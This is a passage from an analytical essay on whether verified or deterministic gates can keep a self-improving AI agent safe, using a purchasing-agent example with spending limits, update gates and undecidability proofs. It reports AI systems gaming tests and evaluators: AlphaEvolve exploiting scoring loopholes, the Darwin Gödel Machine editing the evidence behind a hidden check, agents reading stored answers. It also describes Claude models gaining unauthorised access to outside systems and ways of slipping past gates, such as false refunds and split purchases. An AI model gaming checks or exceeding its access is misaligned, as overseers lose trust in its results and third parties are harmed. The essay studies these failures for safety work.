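A verified operating-system kernel would remove some of that risk. The best-known example, seL4, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Moon and Varshney point out that this proof excludes hardware faults, and they exclude them too. For the spending gate, such a fault could be a single wrong bit in memory. The number 70 is 1000110 in binary, and if the first digit changes to 0, the gate's record becomes 6. The gate would then accept a request for $94, bringing real spending to $164, even though it had followed its program correctly. Engineers can make such faults rare with error-correcting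 memory.

A gate also needs a compiler to translate its verified source code into instructions for the processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

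By early 2011, the development version of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could no longer find a mistranslation, after about six years of processor time. It had none of the middle-stage errors that Yang and colleagues had found in all the other compilers. Testing remained useful, however. In a reply to Regehr, in *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer reported that after 64-bit integers were added, Csmith found cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. These errors are inconvenient, but they don't produce a faulty gate because the compiler stops.

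Verified systems that communicate over networks are closer to a working gate, because they must exchange messages with unverified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. IronFleet and Verdi make several servers behave like one reliable server, and Chapar keeps copies of data on several servers. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols.

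| Location of the bugs | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs assume that it behaves in certain ways, and the 11 bugs there occurred because it did not. Several have close counterparts in a spending gate:

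- Chapar's verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can duplicate or lose messages. A duplicate could overwrite new data with old. If a gate's payment order arrived twice at the bank, the company might pay twice for a purchase that the gate recorded once.
- Verdi's unverified code for packing and unpacking requests let a client disguise a second command as part of the first. A gate needs similar code to turn an AI's raw output into a typed action, and Moon and Varshney's theorem applies only after that conversion.
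- An operating-system error could leave a Verdi server with only part of its data after a restart. A gate that lost its record and restarted with *s* = 0 would give the agent a new budget.

Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs, so even a report that a proof succeeded depends on software that may fail.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three prototypes and caution against generalising from such a small sample. Their results still support a limited form of premise 1. A long search found no protocol errors in the verified systems, whereas the bug records of mature unverified systems contained many. The failures in the verified systems were concentrated at the boundary of the verified code, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines.

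A safety rule can be proved true because it applies to nothing, a failure that is harder to notice than a crash. Moon and Varshney found an example in their own work on a document-lookup agent. Their specification template had a field for recording certain privileged actions, but the field did not suit this agent. When the language model that wrote the specification could see the agent's code, it left the field empty. The rule "every action in this field must be permitted" was then true because the field contained no actions. Dafny verified the result, which also passed the three automatic checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch worthless specifications. The finished program would have had a valid proof but no control over the actions that mattered. They recommend also checking that each safety rule applies to at least one thing that can happen.

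### Deterministic gates without proofs

For comparison, *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system with deterministic gates that nobody has verified. The "factory" is a set of scripts that AI agents use to turn a written specification into tested software. Agents can propose improvements to the scripts, and a person approves or rejects each one. Gates in the scripts use the exit codes of tests, not an agent's statement that it has finished, to decide whether a task has passed.

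Zhang recorded ten defects in these gates. The factory's own gate tests found none of them. A second AI agent, commissioned to test the factory independently, found eight in versions that had passed those tests. A production run and an earlier acceptance test revealed the other two.

At least three of the defects could have let faulty work through. One gate was supposed to confirm that a required test existed, but it accepted a comment containing the test's identifier. Another handled a verdict in a way that let "pass" hide unresolved defects, and a third rule made the final stage skip too many tests. Other defects could have blocked sound work. One gate reported 15 of 16 tests as missing because two programs marked the ends of lines differently.

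The bugs in the verified distributed systems were around the decision logic, whereas many of those in Zhang's factory were inside it. A proof that covered every input would have caught some of these, such as a bug in a gate that had been tested only on one-item lists. It would not have corrected two prompts that contained wrong cross-references, and it would have needed an exact definition of when a test counts as present. The comparison is rough, because Zhang studied six related projects run by one person over 20 days, and the factory's own pipeline wrote the paper. But a small sample is enough to show that a gate can pass its own tests and still be wrong.

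### Test environments that were not isolated

Sometimes a boundary that everyone relies on does not exist. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

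Neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the tests knew about the misconfiguration, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models reached the internet without having to defeat any isolation. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have exposed the problem.

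Even after Anthropic started looking, it took time to establish which tests had internet access. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, where Anthropic found a fourth incident in August 2026, seven months after it occurred. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

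These incidents are evidence about premise 3, not against proofs, because the tests had no verified gate. The open connection would have bypassed even a perfect gate on the models' permitted actions. Designers can reduce this risk by trying to reach the outside world from inside the environment before each run and confirming that the attempts fail. This test can miss an unusual route, but it is well suited to finding an ordinary internet connection left open by mistake.

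### Whether designers can find the gaps first

Defenders of verified gates can reply that all of these errors are ordinary engineering faults. Moon and Varshney argue that a mismatch between a proof and the running program has "an audit trail and a remediation path that capability scaling does not affect". Sistla and colleagues argue that each bypass of a formal gate has a specific cause that engineers can fix, whereas changing a learned judge's prompt may leave it vulnerable to inputs similar to those that fooled it before.

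The evidence supports much of this reply. Fonseca and colleagues' testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, and can focus on the small amount of code connecting verified and unverified parts. McCann's random tests found a fault almost at once. A forgotten account or an open connection also doesn't become more open when the AI improves.

However, a more capable AI may find the same gap sooner, so each gap can become more dangerous even if the number of gaps stays the same. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment in 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

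In a simple model, the designers and the system search independently for a single gap. If the designers find it at an average rate *d* and the system at an average rate *a*, the chance that the system finds it first is *a*/(*a* + *d*). This is 50% when the rates are equal and 80% if the system becomes four times as fast while the designers do not. With five independent gaps and equal rates, the chance that the designers find all five first is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

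Designers have advantages that this model omits. They can search for gaps before deployment, and they can use capable AI models to help, as Zhang and Sistla and colleagues did. They can also start with fewer gaps by choosing a narrow interface and keeping the unverified code small. But a repair can create a new gap, as when the fix for one defect in Zhang's factory introduced another. Repairs also cannot undo an irreversible action, and the people affected may not know about it. Anthropic had contacted two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

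## Harmful behaviour that satisfies the gate's rules

Even if the company closes every account outside the gate and fixes every bug in the code around it, the gate still influences how the purchasing agent develops, because the selection loop keeps the scripts that score well among those whose requests pass. When the gate blocks one way of scoring well, the loop selects scripts that score well in other ways. If one of those ways is harmful, premise 4 is false, and a gate that never changes will keep approving it for as long as the loop runs.

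### Refunds that never arrive

The $100 spending gate has a flaw of this kind. It treats a refund as a negative payment, so when the agent sends spend(−100), the gate subtracts 100 from its record of spending, whether or not the supplier has returned any money.

| Request | Recorded total | Money paid out so far |
|---|---|---|
| spend(100) | 100 | 100 |
| spend(−100), but no money comes back | 0 | 100 |
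| spend(100) | 100 | 200 |

Every verdict here is correct. The recorded total never exceeds $100, and the proof still holds. But each false refund frees another $100, so after *k* of them the company can have paid out 100(*k* + 1) dollars.

This can happen even if the agent isn't dishonest. One rewritten script might cancel an order and record the refund immediately, before the supplier agrees to it. Whenever a supplier keeps the money, the recorded spending is too low. The script completes more purchases than one that waits for the supplier's answer, so the loop keeps it.

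The designers stored *s* in the gate's own memory so that the agent could not misreport its past spending, but the gate accepted refund requests from the agent, so the agent could misreport it anyway. The designers can fix this by lowering *s* only when the bank confirms that the money has arrived, which adds the bank's message to the trusted base. The fix is easy once someone notices the problem, but the proof did not reveal it. The proof showed that the record matches the gate's payment events, and the false refund counted as a payment of −$100.

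### Goodhart's law for a rule that never moves

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In its basic model, which closely resembles a gate, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can only measure a proxy *M*, and permits exactly the states in which *M* is at least some threshold *c*. For the spending gate, *M* is the unspent part of the recorded budget and *c* is zero.

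*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose an update gate installs any new version that scores at least 3 on a test, and the score is the version's true quality plus luck, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A version that scores exactly 3 has an expected true quality of only 1.5. This problem affects gates that rely on test results or learned scores, but not gates that check a running total, which has no such noise.

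In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy works within the range people have observed but fails outside it. The company might let orders under $20 skip human review because small orders have always been for stationery. A loop that rewards completed purchases can then produce agents that split one large purchase into dozens of small ones, which nobody had seen when the company wrote the rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

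*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who raises pupils' grades by editing the grade book has changed the measure without teaching them anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. They class it as *adversarial* Goodhart when an agent with different goals does it instead of the regulator. The false refund, which lowers recorded spending without bringing back any money, is an example. A loop that selects for completed purchases can produce the same result without a plan, even though "adversarial" suggests one.

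How much damage follows depends on the largest gaps between proxy and goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of these gaps determines which form applies, with long tails favouring the strong form. Their theorem concerns maximising a measure, not satisfying a pass-or-fail rule, but it suggests asking how much harm the worst action a gate permits could do. A long search can do only limited damage if the worst permitted purchase wastes $100, but average behaviour is a poor guide to the risk if one permitted email could ruin the company.

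### How soon a search finds a harmful action

Suppose one permitted action in a million is harmful, and the loop tries *N* = 1,000,000 permitted actions chosen independently at random. The chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, or about 63%. After three million tries, the chance is about 95%.

A directed search can find a harmful action in far fewer attempts than random guessing. If an action consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million combinations. Suppose only one is harmful, and the score rises a little with each choice that matches it. The loop can then change one choice at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and reach the harmful combination after at most 20 changes. Real scores rarely rise so smoothly, but when partial versions of the harmful behaviour also raise the score, a loop that builds on earlier successes is nearer to this case than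 to random guessing.

Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose the company requires approval for any machine costing more than $50. The agent buys a motor for $30, a frame for $35 and a controller for $30, and somebody in the workshop assembles them. Each purchase satisfies the approval rule, and the $95 total is within the budget, but the company now owns a machine that nobody approved.

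Reviewing actions one at a time will miss such combinations, and there are too many combinations to review individually. An agent with four possible actions has more than a million possible sequences of ten actions. A gate that records past actions can enforce some rules about sequences, but someone must first think of the sequence to forbid. If two agents with separate gates each buy half of the parts, neither gate has the complete record.

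### Fixed evaluators that searches have exploited

In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to one marked block of a program, and a separate scoring program, which the search cannot alter, runs and ranks the results. This resembles premise 2, yet *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the scoring program checked a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere.

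For example, suppose a function must be positive everywhere, but the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2π*x*) equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them, so the checker approves it. Proving that the checker applies its rule correctly would not prevent this, because the function satisfies the rule.

Designers can often repair the rule, but it takes work. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a geometry project that also used AlphaEvolve, revising the scoring program until it matched the intended mathematical goal took more time than any other task. The researchers could compare the results with a precise goal, but someone writing rules for an AI agent usually doesn't have one.

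The Darwin Gödel Machine gamed the hallucination check described earlier even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the check. The agent could still edit the code that produced the check's evidence, so the check applied its rule correctly to evidence that the agent controlled, much as the spending gate does with a false refund. If a gate's rules depend on evidence, premise 2 must also cover whatever produces that evidence.

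A proved rule can have a similar defect. In Moon and Varshney's document-lookup agent, a safety rule held only because the record it applied to was empty. Three automatic checks tested for other faults and missed this one. One confirmed that the specification was well formed. Another removed most of the proof's central assumption and passed only if verification then failed. The third inserted a plausible modelling mistake and also passed only if verification failed.

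Both deliberate errors were in the proof file and tested the general structure of the proof, so neither revealed that one of the safety rules had nothing to apply to. A more direct test would make the program perform a forbidden lookup and check whether the specification rejects it. Moon and Varshney call the difference between a policy and what its designers meant a "property-completeness gap".

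### Eleven failures in working improvement loops

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrite an AI agent's instructions. One language model proposes new instructions, another usually grades the results, and the loop keeps the version with the better score. Wahi used ten test suites, nine on contracts and compliance documents and one on code quality, and recorded eleven ways the scores became misleading.

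In one case, the judge favoured explanations that contained certain keywords. The optimiser added a standard preamble full of them, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

In another, agents found stored answers in their working environment and scored 47 out of 47. The same agent scored 68.1% once Wahi removed the answers and the tools for reaching them. The suite contained a faulty case that no honest analysis could pass, so the perfect score showed that they had cheated. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would "output this exact string".

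*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded adversarial Goodhart from its results because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. It warned that later models might be able to, and that the relationships it measured might then no longer hold.

The case most relevant to deterministic gates came from the code-quality suite, where a language model rated code from 1 to 5 and the loop tried to bring its ratings closer to human ones. The optimiser replaced the rating guide with a placeholder. The model then produced text without ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing rating. On average, these 3s were closer to the human ratings than the model's original ratings had been, which lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the placeholder as the best version of the guide so far.

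Wahi concludes that deterministic checks should be able to overrule a language-model judge. The keyword case supports this, but the empty guide points to a different problem. The program that inserted the default rating, the error calculation and the selection rule were all deterministic, and each worked as specified. An agent cannot persuade a deterministic check, but the check may still measure the wrong thing. Wahi acknowledges that "deterministic checks are only as good as their enumeration".

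The improved system's record is encouraging but modest. In about 50 rounds, its automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the mechanical checks and a language-model reviewer. The system reversed them only after test performance fell, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the empty rating guide, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. All the models came from one family, and most test suites had fewer than 20 cases.

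### Rules that were adequate when people wrote them

Premise 4 can also become false without any change to the gate. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models edit small programs that decide whether to carry out a request, to make them more efficient. The original program checked the user's permission every time. An optimised version passed every test, but it stored the answer and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed.

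The researchers then introduced permissions that depend on a second grant held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant did not change the token's version number, so the optimised program kept acting without permission. The original program, which checked each request, remained correct.

The main experiment had 48 runs and used archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. The new kind of permission appeared after eight rounds of fully tested improvement. When the software chose programs by their stored scores, it selected an unsafe one in 22 of the 48 runs, and it was still selecting the same 22 programs after 100 rounds. Each of those runs' archives also contained a correct program. When the software ran the updated tests on the same archives, it chose a program that passed them all in every one of the 48 runs.

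All 22 failures occurred with one of the two language models that edited the programs, so the failure rate may differ in other systems. The mechanism is more general, because a test result shows only that a program was acceptable under the conditions at the time. A loop that counts a past result as permanent approval will keep rewarding whatever those conditions allowed.

The study also found that correctly rejecting an update can leave an unsafe program running, because a common rule keeps the current program when every proposed replacement fails. The researchers had two language models propose repairs for 42 programs that were already unsafe. All the available proposals failed in six cases with one model and in eight with the other. The rule left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases, whereas switching back to the original program restored safety in all 14. An update gate therefore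 needs a fallback that passes the current tests, or it must pause the system if no fallback does.

These were controlled tasks with a correct original program and a clear external statement of what each user was allowed to do. They still show a tension between premise 2, which requires the rules to stay as they are, and premise 4, which requires them to exclude harm in the world as it is now. If the company's bank introduces instant credit, a rule about recorded payments may need to change even though nobody has changed the gate.

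### Narrow interfaces and catastrophe-only rules

Premise 4 fails when *S*, the histories that the rules permit, overlaps with *H*, the harmful ones. Designers can reduce the overlap by making *S* smaller, most simply by taking actions away from the agent. As Moon and Varshney put it, "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it".

Taking refund requests away from the purchasing agent eliminates the false-refund flaw. It also makes the agent's remaining behaviour easier to review, because cutting the possible actions from four to three cuts the number of ten-step sequences from over a million to 59,049. But a purchasing agent must be able to pay, and buying the stolen customer database in the earlier example took only one ordinary payment. A list of approved suppliers would exclude that seller, but not an approved supplier that started selling the same data.

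The designers could also aim the rules at a smaller *H*, forbidding only a few catastrophic effects rather than defining good purchasing. Moon and Varshney list several that an agent would have to cause through an identifiable action, including sending model weights to an unapproved destination, destroying files, irreversibly transferring money, and tampering with monitoring or training systems. Such rules don't have to serve as a proxy for everything the company values, so they are less vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

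This is probably the strongest defence of premise 4, provided that people don't overstate it. It leaves smaller harms to other safeguards, and it works best when a catastrophe has to include an action that the gate can recognise. The gate can recognise an attempt to copy model weights to an unapproved address, but not an attempt to persuade an employee to copy them, since each message may satisfy every rule about messages. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude manipulation from their guarantee.

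### Safety margins

If the error in what the gate records has a known maximum, designers can also allow for it by setting a stricter limit than the one they need. For example, if suppliers add delivery charges of up to 25% that the gate doesn't record, a recorded limit of $80 keeps real spending within $100.

A margin does much less against an error that the agent can repeat. With a limit of $80, the agent can still pay out $240 after two false refunds. The stricter limit reduces the loss from each repetition, but not the number of repetitions. Before relying on a margin, designers need a reason to believe that the gap it covers is bounded.

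Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation leaves the familiar range, so the company could instead apply a margin to the search, by testing fewer candidates or rejecting scripts that behave very differently from those it has studied. If one action in a million is harmful, 10,000 random tries have only about a 1% chance of finding one. However, the loop will also miss some good ideas, and a directed search may still reach the harmful action early.

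*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes software that can make its own rules stricter automatically after tests, but always needs a person's approval to loosen them. In one demonstration, after evidence of near misses, the system lowered its threshold for alerting someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59.

If *S* contains no harmful history, no subset of it does either, so tightening the rule cannot make premise 4 false, as long as refusal is itself safe. But if *S* already contains harmful histories, a tighter rule may remove only harmless ones.

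### Fresh tests outside the loop

Hiding a test from the agent is not enough if the loop keeps using the same test. Suppose an update gate uses a test of ten yes-or-no questions and installs any candidate that answers them all correctly. A candidate that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. Among 5,000 guessing candidates, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%, even if nobody leaks a question. If the gate then gives each successful candidate ten new questions, the chance that any of them passes both tests is about 0.5%.

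In practice, solutions found by a search often score worse on a separate test than on the test that guided the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. The usual workflow included finding out why results were worse on held-out measures than on the measures the search had optimised.

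Wahi splits each suite that is large enough at the start and withholds one part, including its questions, answers and failures, from the models that propose changes. On the largest suite, one improvement run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the agent had learned something general. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, too few to reveal anything but gross failures.

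Wahi also made the accidental impossible case into a deliberate safeguard by planting cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can detect a leak that nobody had imagined, but an agent that recognised the planted cases could fail them on purpose.

Soni makes fresh testing a formal condition for accepting an improvement. Each new capability must pass tests that people wrote before building it, so the system never chooses its own target. For self-improvement, the gate enforces five invariants, and a program checked them on all 72 possible inputs to a small model of the gate:

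- The gate accepts a change only if it brings a verified gain and passes adversarial tests.
- The system that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- People can reverse every accepted change in one step.
- The gate accepts nothing on the basis of outdated tests alone.
- The decision depends on externally verified correctness, not on the model's reported confidence.

Soni also built a deliberately broken version of the gate for each of the five invariants to test whether the checking program would find the fault, and it found all five. This test guards against a checker that approves everything, and would also help guard against empty specifications.

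In a trial with a small language model on real hardware, the loop raised accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70% by adopting a strategy the system had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that had become more confident but not more accurate, and another that had become less accurate. On tasks that a capable model could already solve, the gate accepted no changes. So a strict acceptance rule can allow real improvement, although the evidence comes from a single hardware run that Soni designed and graded.

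The check of the 72 inputs shows how the gate responds to tests that someone has labelled fresh or outdated, but not whether the fresh tests cover the harms that matter. In the study of authorisation programs, the software used updated tests to choose a program in each of 48 runs, and those tests detected no unsafe programs among the ones chosen. When the researchers combined the same kinds of events in new ways, 6 of the 48 chosen programs still acted without permission, compared with 24 when the software had relied on old scores.

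## Deciding whether a self-modification is safe to install

An update gate has to judge a program, whereas an action gate only has to judge a request and can ignore the program behind it. If the purchasing agent proposes a new script for choosing suppliers, the update gate has to accept or reject the script before it runs, and a wrong approval covers every order the script places. Rice's theorem, which an action gate avoids, therefore applies directly to an update gate.

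### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

The main theorem of *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The gate receives the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, and it must always return a verdict. A sound and complete gate would accept *q* exactly when *q* scores higher than *p*.

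No program can do this. Suppose someone had written such a gate, *V*.

1. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Let *q* be a program that, on input 0, runs *V* on the pair (*p*, *q*). If *V* accepts, *q* outputs 0. If *V* rejects, *q* outputs 1.
3. Suppose *V* accepts *q*. Then *q* outputs 0 and scores no higher than *p*, so *V* is not sound.
4. Suppose *V* rejects *q*. Then *q* outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so *V* is not complete.

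In step 2, *q* has to refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist in any general-purpose programming language. Because *V* always returns a verdict, *q* always finishes.

The same argument applies to any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as at least one program scores higher than another. The candidate imitates the worse program if the gate accepts it and the better one if the gate rejects it. The score can measure safety, so a candidate could be harmful if accepted and harmless if rejected.

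The problem remains even if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. The list could consist of copies of *p* and a single candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't. The gate then either picks a candidate that is not an improvement or passes over one that is.

These are worst-case results, with proofs checked in Lean. They rule out a gate that classifies every candidate correctly, but they do not imply that self-improvement is impossible or that ordinary candidates behave like *q*.

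### Random, hidden and changing gates

Randomising the verdict does not help, because a deterministic program could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict.

Hiding the gate's code prevents the system from copying it into a candidate. The gate still gives the wrong verdict on some candidate, but the system may be unable to write that candidate. This can be a useful defence, but it weakens as the system observes verdicts or reviewers' comments and learns to predict the gate.

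A gate could also change its internal state after each verdict. But it is an ordinary gate in any one state, so the theorem gives a candidate that defeats it in that state.

The theorem covers only fully automated gates, so it does not apply to a gate that consults a person. People also make mistakes, but this proof does not show that their mistakes are unavoidable.

### Exhaustive checking within limits

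The proof relies on *q* being able to wait as long as the verdict takes. Suppose instead that a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps, and that the gate considers at most *B* proposals, each generated within a fixed time. The gate can then run the current program and every proposal for *T* steps and return the first proposal with a higher score. It always finishes, returns only improvements, and finds one if the proposals include one. With *T* at one million and *B* at 100, running the programs takes at most 101 million steps.

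A candidate that runs this gate inside itself gets no answer in time, because the gate takes more than *T* steps. The candidate therefore scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

Checking can require a great deal of computation, and Pérez-Acle's result about time limits shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The finite memory of real computers doesn't by itself make the problem manageable, because a program with *m* bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ different states, and deciding whether it will ever do something forbidden can take about that many steps. For 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, this is more than 10⁹⁰ steps. The checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

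### How accepted updates can make a system worse

Exhaustive checking guarantees improvement only in the timed score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes a construction in which that score rises with every update while the true score, which has no time limit, falls. The smallest interesting case has six tasks and three updates. Each update makes the program fast at one task and wrong on another.

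| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| *p*₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| *p*₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *p*₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate is right, by its own measure, to accept all three updates. A common safeguard, which rejects any update that fails a task the previous version passed, would also accept them. The slow answers already count as failures, so no measured result gets worse.

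None of these programs runs the gate's code or tries to deceive anyone. But if the six tasks were tests for different kinds of unauthorised payment, the agent would have become faster at catching three kinds and stopped catching the other three.

Designers can detect the decline by occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. Given enough time, *p*₀ scores 6 and *p*₃ scores 3. It is an open question how quickly the true score can fall if the system adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

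*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent with a different safeguard: any self-modification with an unusually large gain is held for review. This could catch a sudden exploit, but in the example above the score rises by only one point at a time. The agent cannot change its graders, yet two of the verifiers its operator wrote were exploitable for a full iteration before he or she fixed them.

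### Predicting whether safety will survive

Designers might want to know before an update whether a safe system will remain safe afterwards. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) studies a fixed update rule that turns every program into a successor. The central theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its successor has the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status, rather than to safety itself.

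The theorem has four assumptions:

- Safety depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs.
- If two programs behave identically, so do their successors. This excludes an update such as "delete the third line", whose effect depends on how someone wrote the code.
- A program that never answers anything is unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
- The update rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.

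The third assumption fits a duty to answer customers, but not a prohibition on overspending, because a program that does nothing never overspends. The same proof works for prohibitions if the update rule changes whether at least one program behaves safely and leaves this unchanged for at least one other.

Gumbau Mezquita also draws the stronger conclusions that no algorithm can determine whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to remain safe. Neither follows from the theorem, as the paper's own example shows. There, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update removes its answers to every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so the answer to whether a safe program will stay safe is always no. The undecidable question is whether the program was safe before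 the update.

The first conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and its successor outputs on input 0 whatever the current program outputs on input 1. The successor is then safe exactly when the current program outputs 0 on input 1. Knowing that the current program is safe doesn't help us determine this, and no algorithm can determine it for every program.

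The second conclusion fails whenever designers can restrict the updates. Suppose "safe" means never ordering more than $20 of goods at a time. An update can make any change to how the agent chooses suppliers and still be safe, provided it includes a check that blocks larger orders. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the update rule can avoid the theorem but sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

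Suppose a gate checks only a program's behaviour on a finite list of inputs, fixed in advance for each round, and accepts the program if that behaviour is correct. The paper also shows that there is then a sequence of programs that are right on every tested input and wrong on all the others, so the gate accepts each one although none is safe. This limits testing, but it doesn't apply to a gate that relies on proofs about a program's code. For example, the induction for the spending gate covered every possible request without trying any of them.

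The paper also argues that appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a capable supervisor would itself change and need supervision. This argument applies only to a supervisor that modifies itself, not to a gate that stays fixed.

### Safe programs that no rulebook can approve

Pérez-Acle's rulebook theorem is about listing programs rather than predicting what updates will do to them. A gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one describing the permitted programs and the other the forbidden ones. Each verdict needs a certificate, which is evidence that another program can check in finite time. The theorem assumes that candidates are written in a general-purpose language with no limit on time or memory, that the rules concern only visible behaviour, and that the gatekeeper must approve or refuse each program unaltered.

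For a prohibition, the rulebook of forbidden programs can be complete. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program breaks the rule, and anyone can check it by running the program for that long. The rulebook of permitted programs can't be complete, because a finite run without a violation doesn't show that none will ever occur. Neither rulebook can be complete for rules such as "every customer must eventually get an answer" or "published output must not depend on a secret".

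A sound rulebook cannot approve every safe program. For example, a program could search for a certificate of its own safety and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and perform the action, so the rulebook would be unsound. Under a sound rulebook, the search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but never approved. This program is only slightly longer than the one that checks the rulebook's certificates. The rulebook also fails to approve infinitely many other safe programs.

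Such difficult cases may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million small random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each one for 128 steps exposed every violation among the programs with a known answer. This is only weak evidence about a self-improvement loop, because the loop selects candidates that pass the gate instead of drawing them at random.

A safety gate needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none that it must reject, so it doesn't have to determine whether every possible program is safe. Linux already uses such a gate for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the operating system's kernel. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

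### Updates that carry their own proofs

Safety requires only soundness. A gate may therefore demand a proof with every update and reject everything else, and none of the impossibility results above rules this out. The process has four steps:

1. The system submits a new program with a proof that it obeys the safety rule.
2. The gate works out, from the program's code, exactly what the proof has to establish.
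3. A proof checker checks every step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the gate installs the exact code it checked. Otherwise the old version keeps running.

The system has to find the proof, which is the difficult part. The gate only checks it, so the gate never has to decide whether a proof exists. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, uses this kind of gate.

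Suppose the purchasing agent must never order more than $20 of goods at a time. One new script places an order only after checking that the price is at most $20, so the proof that it obeys the rule is a single line. Another has no such check because it buys only from a supplier whose catalogue currently contains nothing above $20. The second script may never break the rule, but nothing in its code proves this, so the gate rejects it.

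*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that, for its own measure of quality, any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements, because proving that the current program scores 0 may require showing that it will never stop. Proving that a candidate scores 1 is easy, since one can run it until it outputs 1. So if the designers already know that the current program scores 0, every real improvement has a certificate. For a prohibition, the difficulty is in the candidate instead, because the proof has to cover everything the candidate might ever do.

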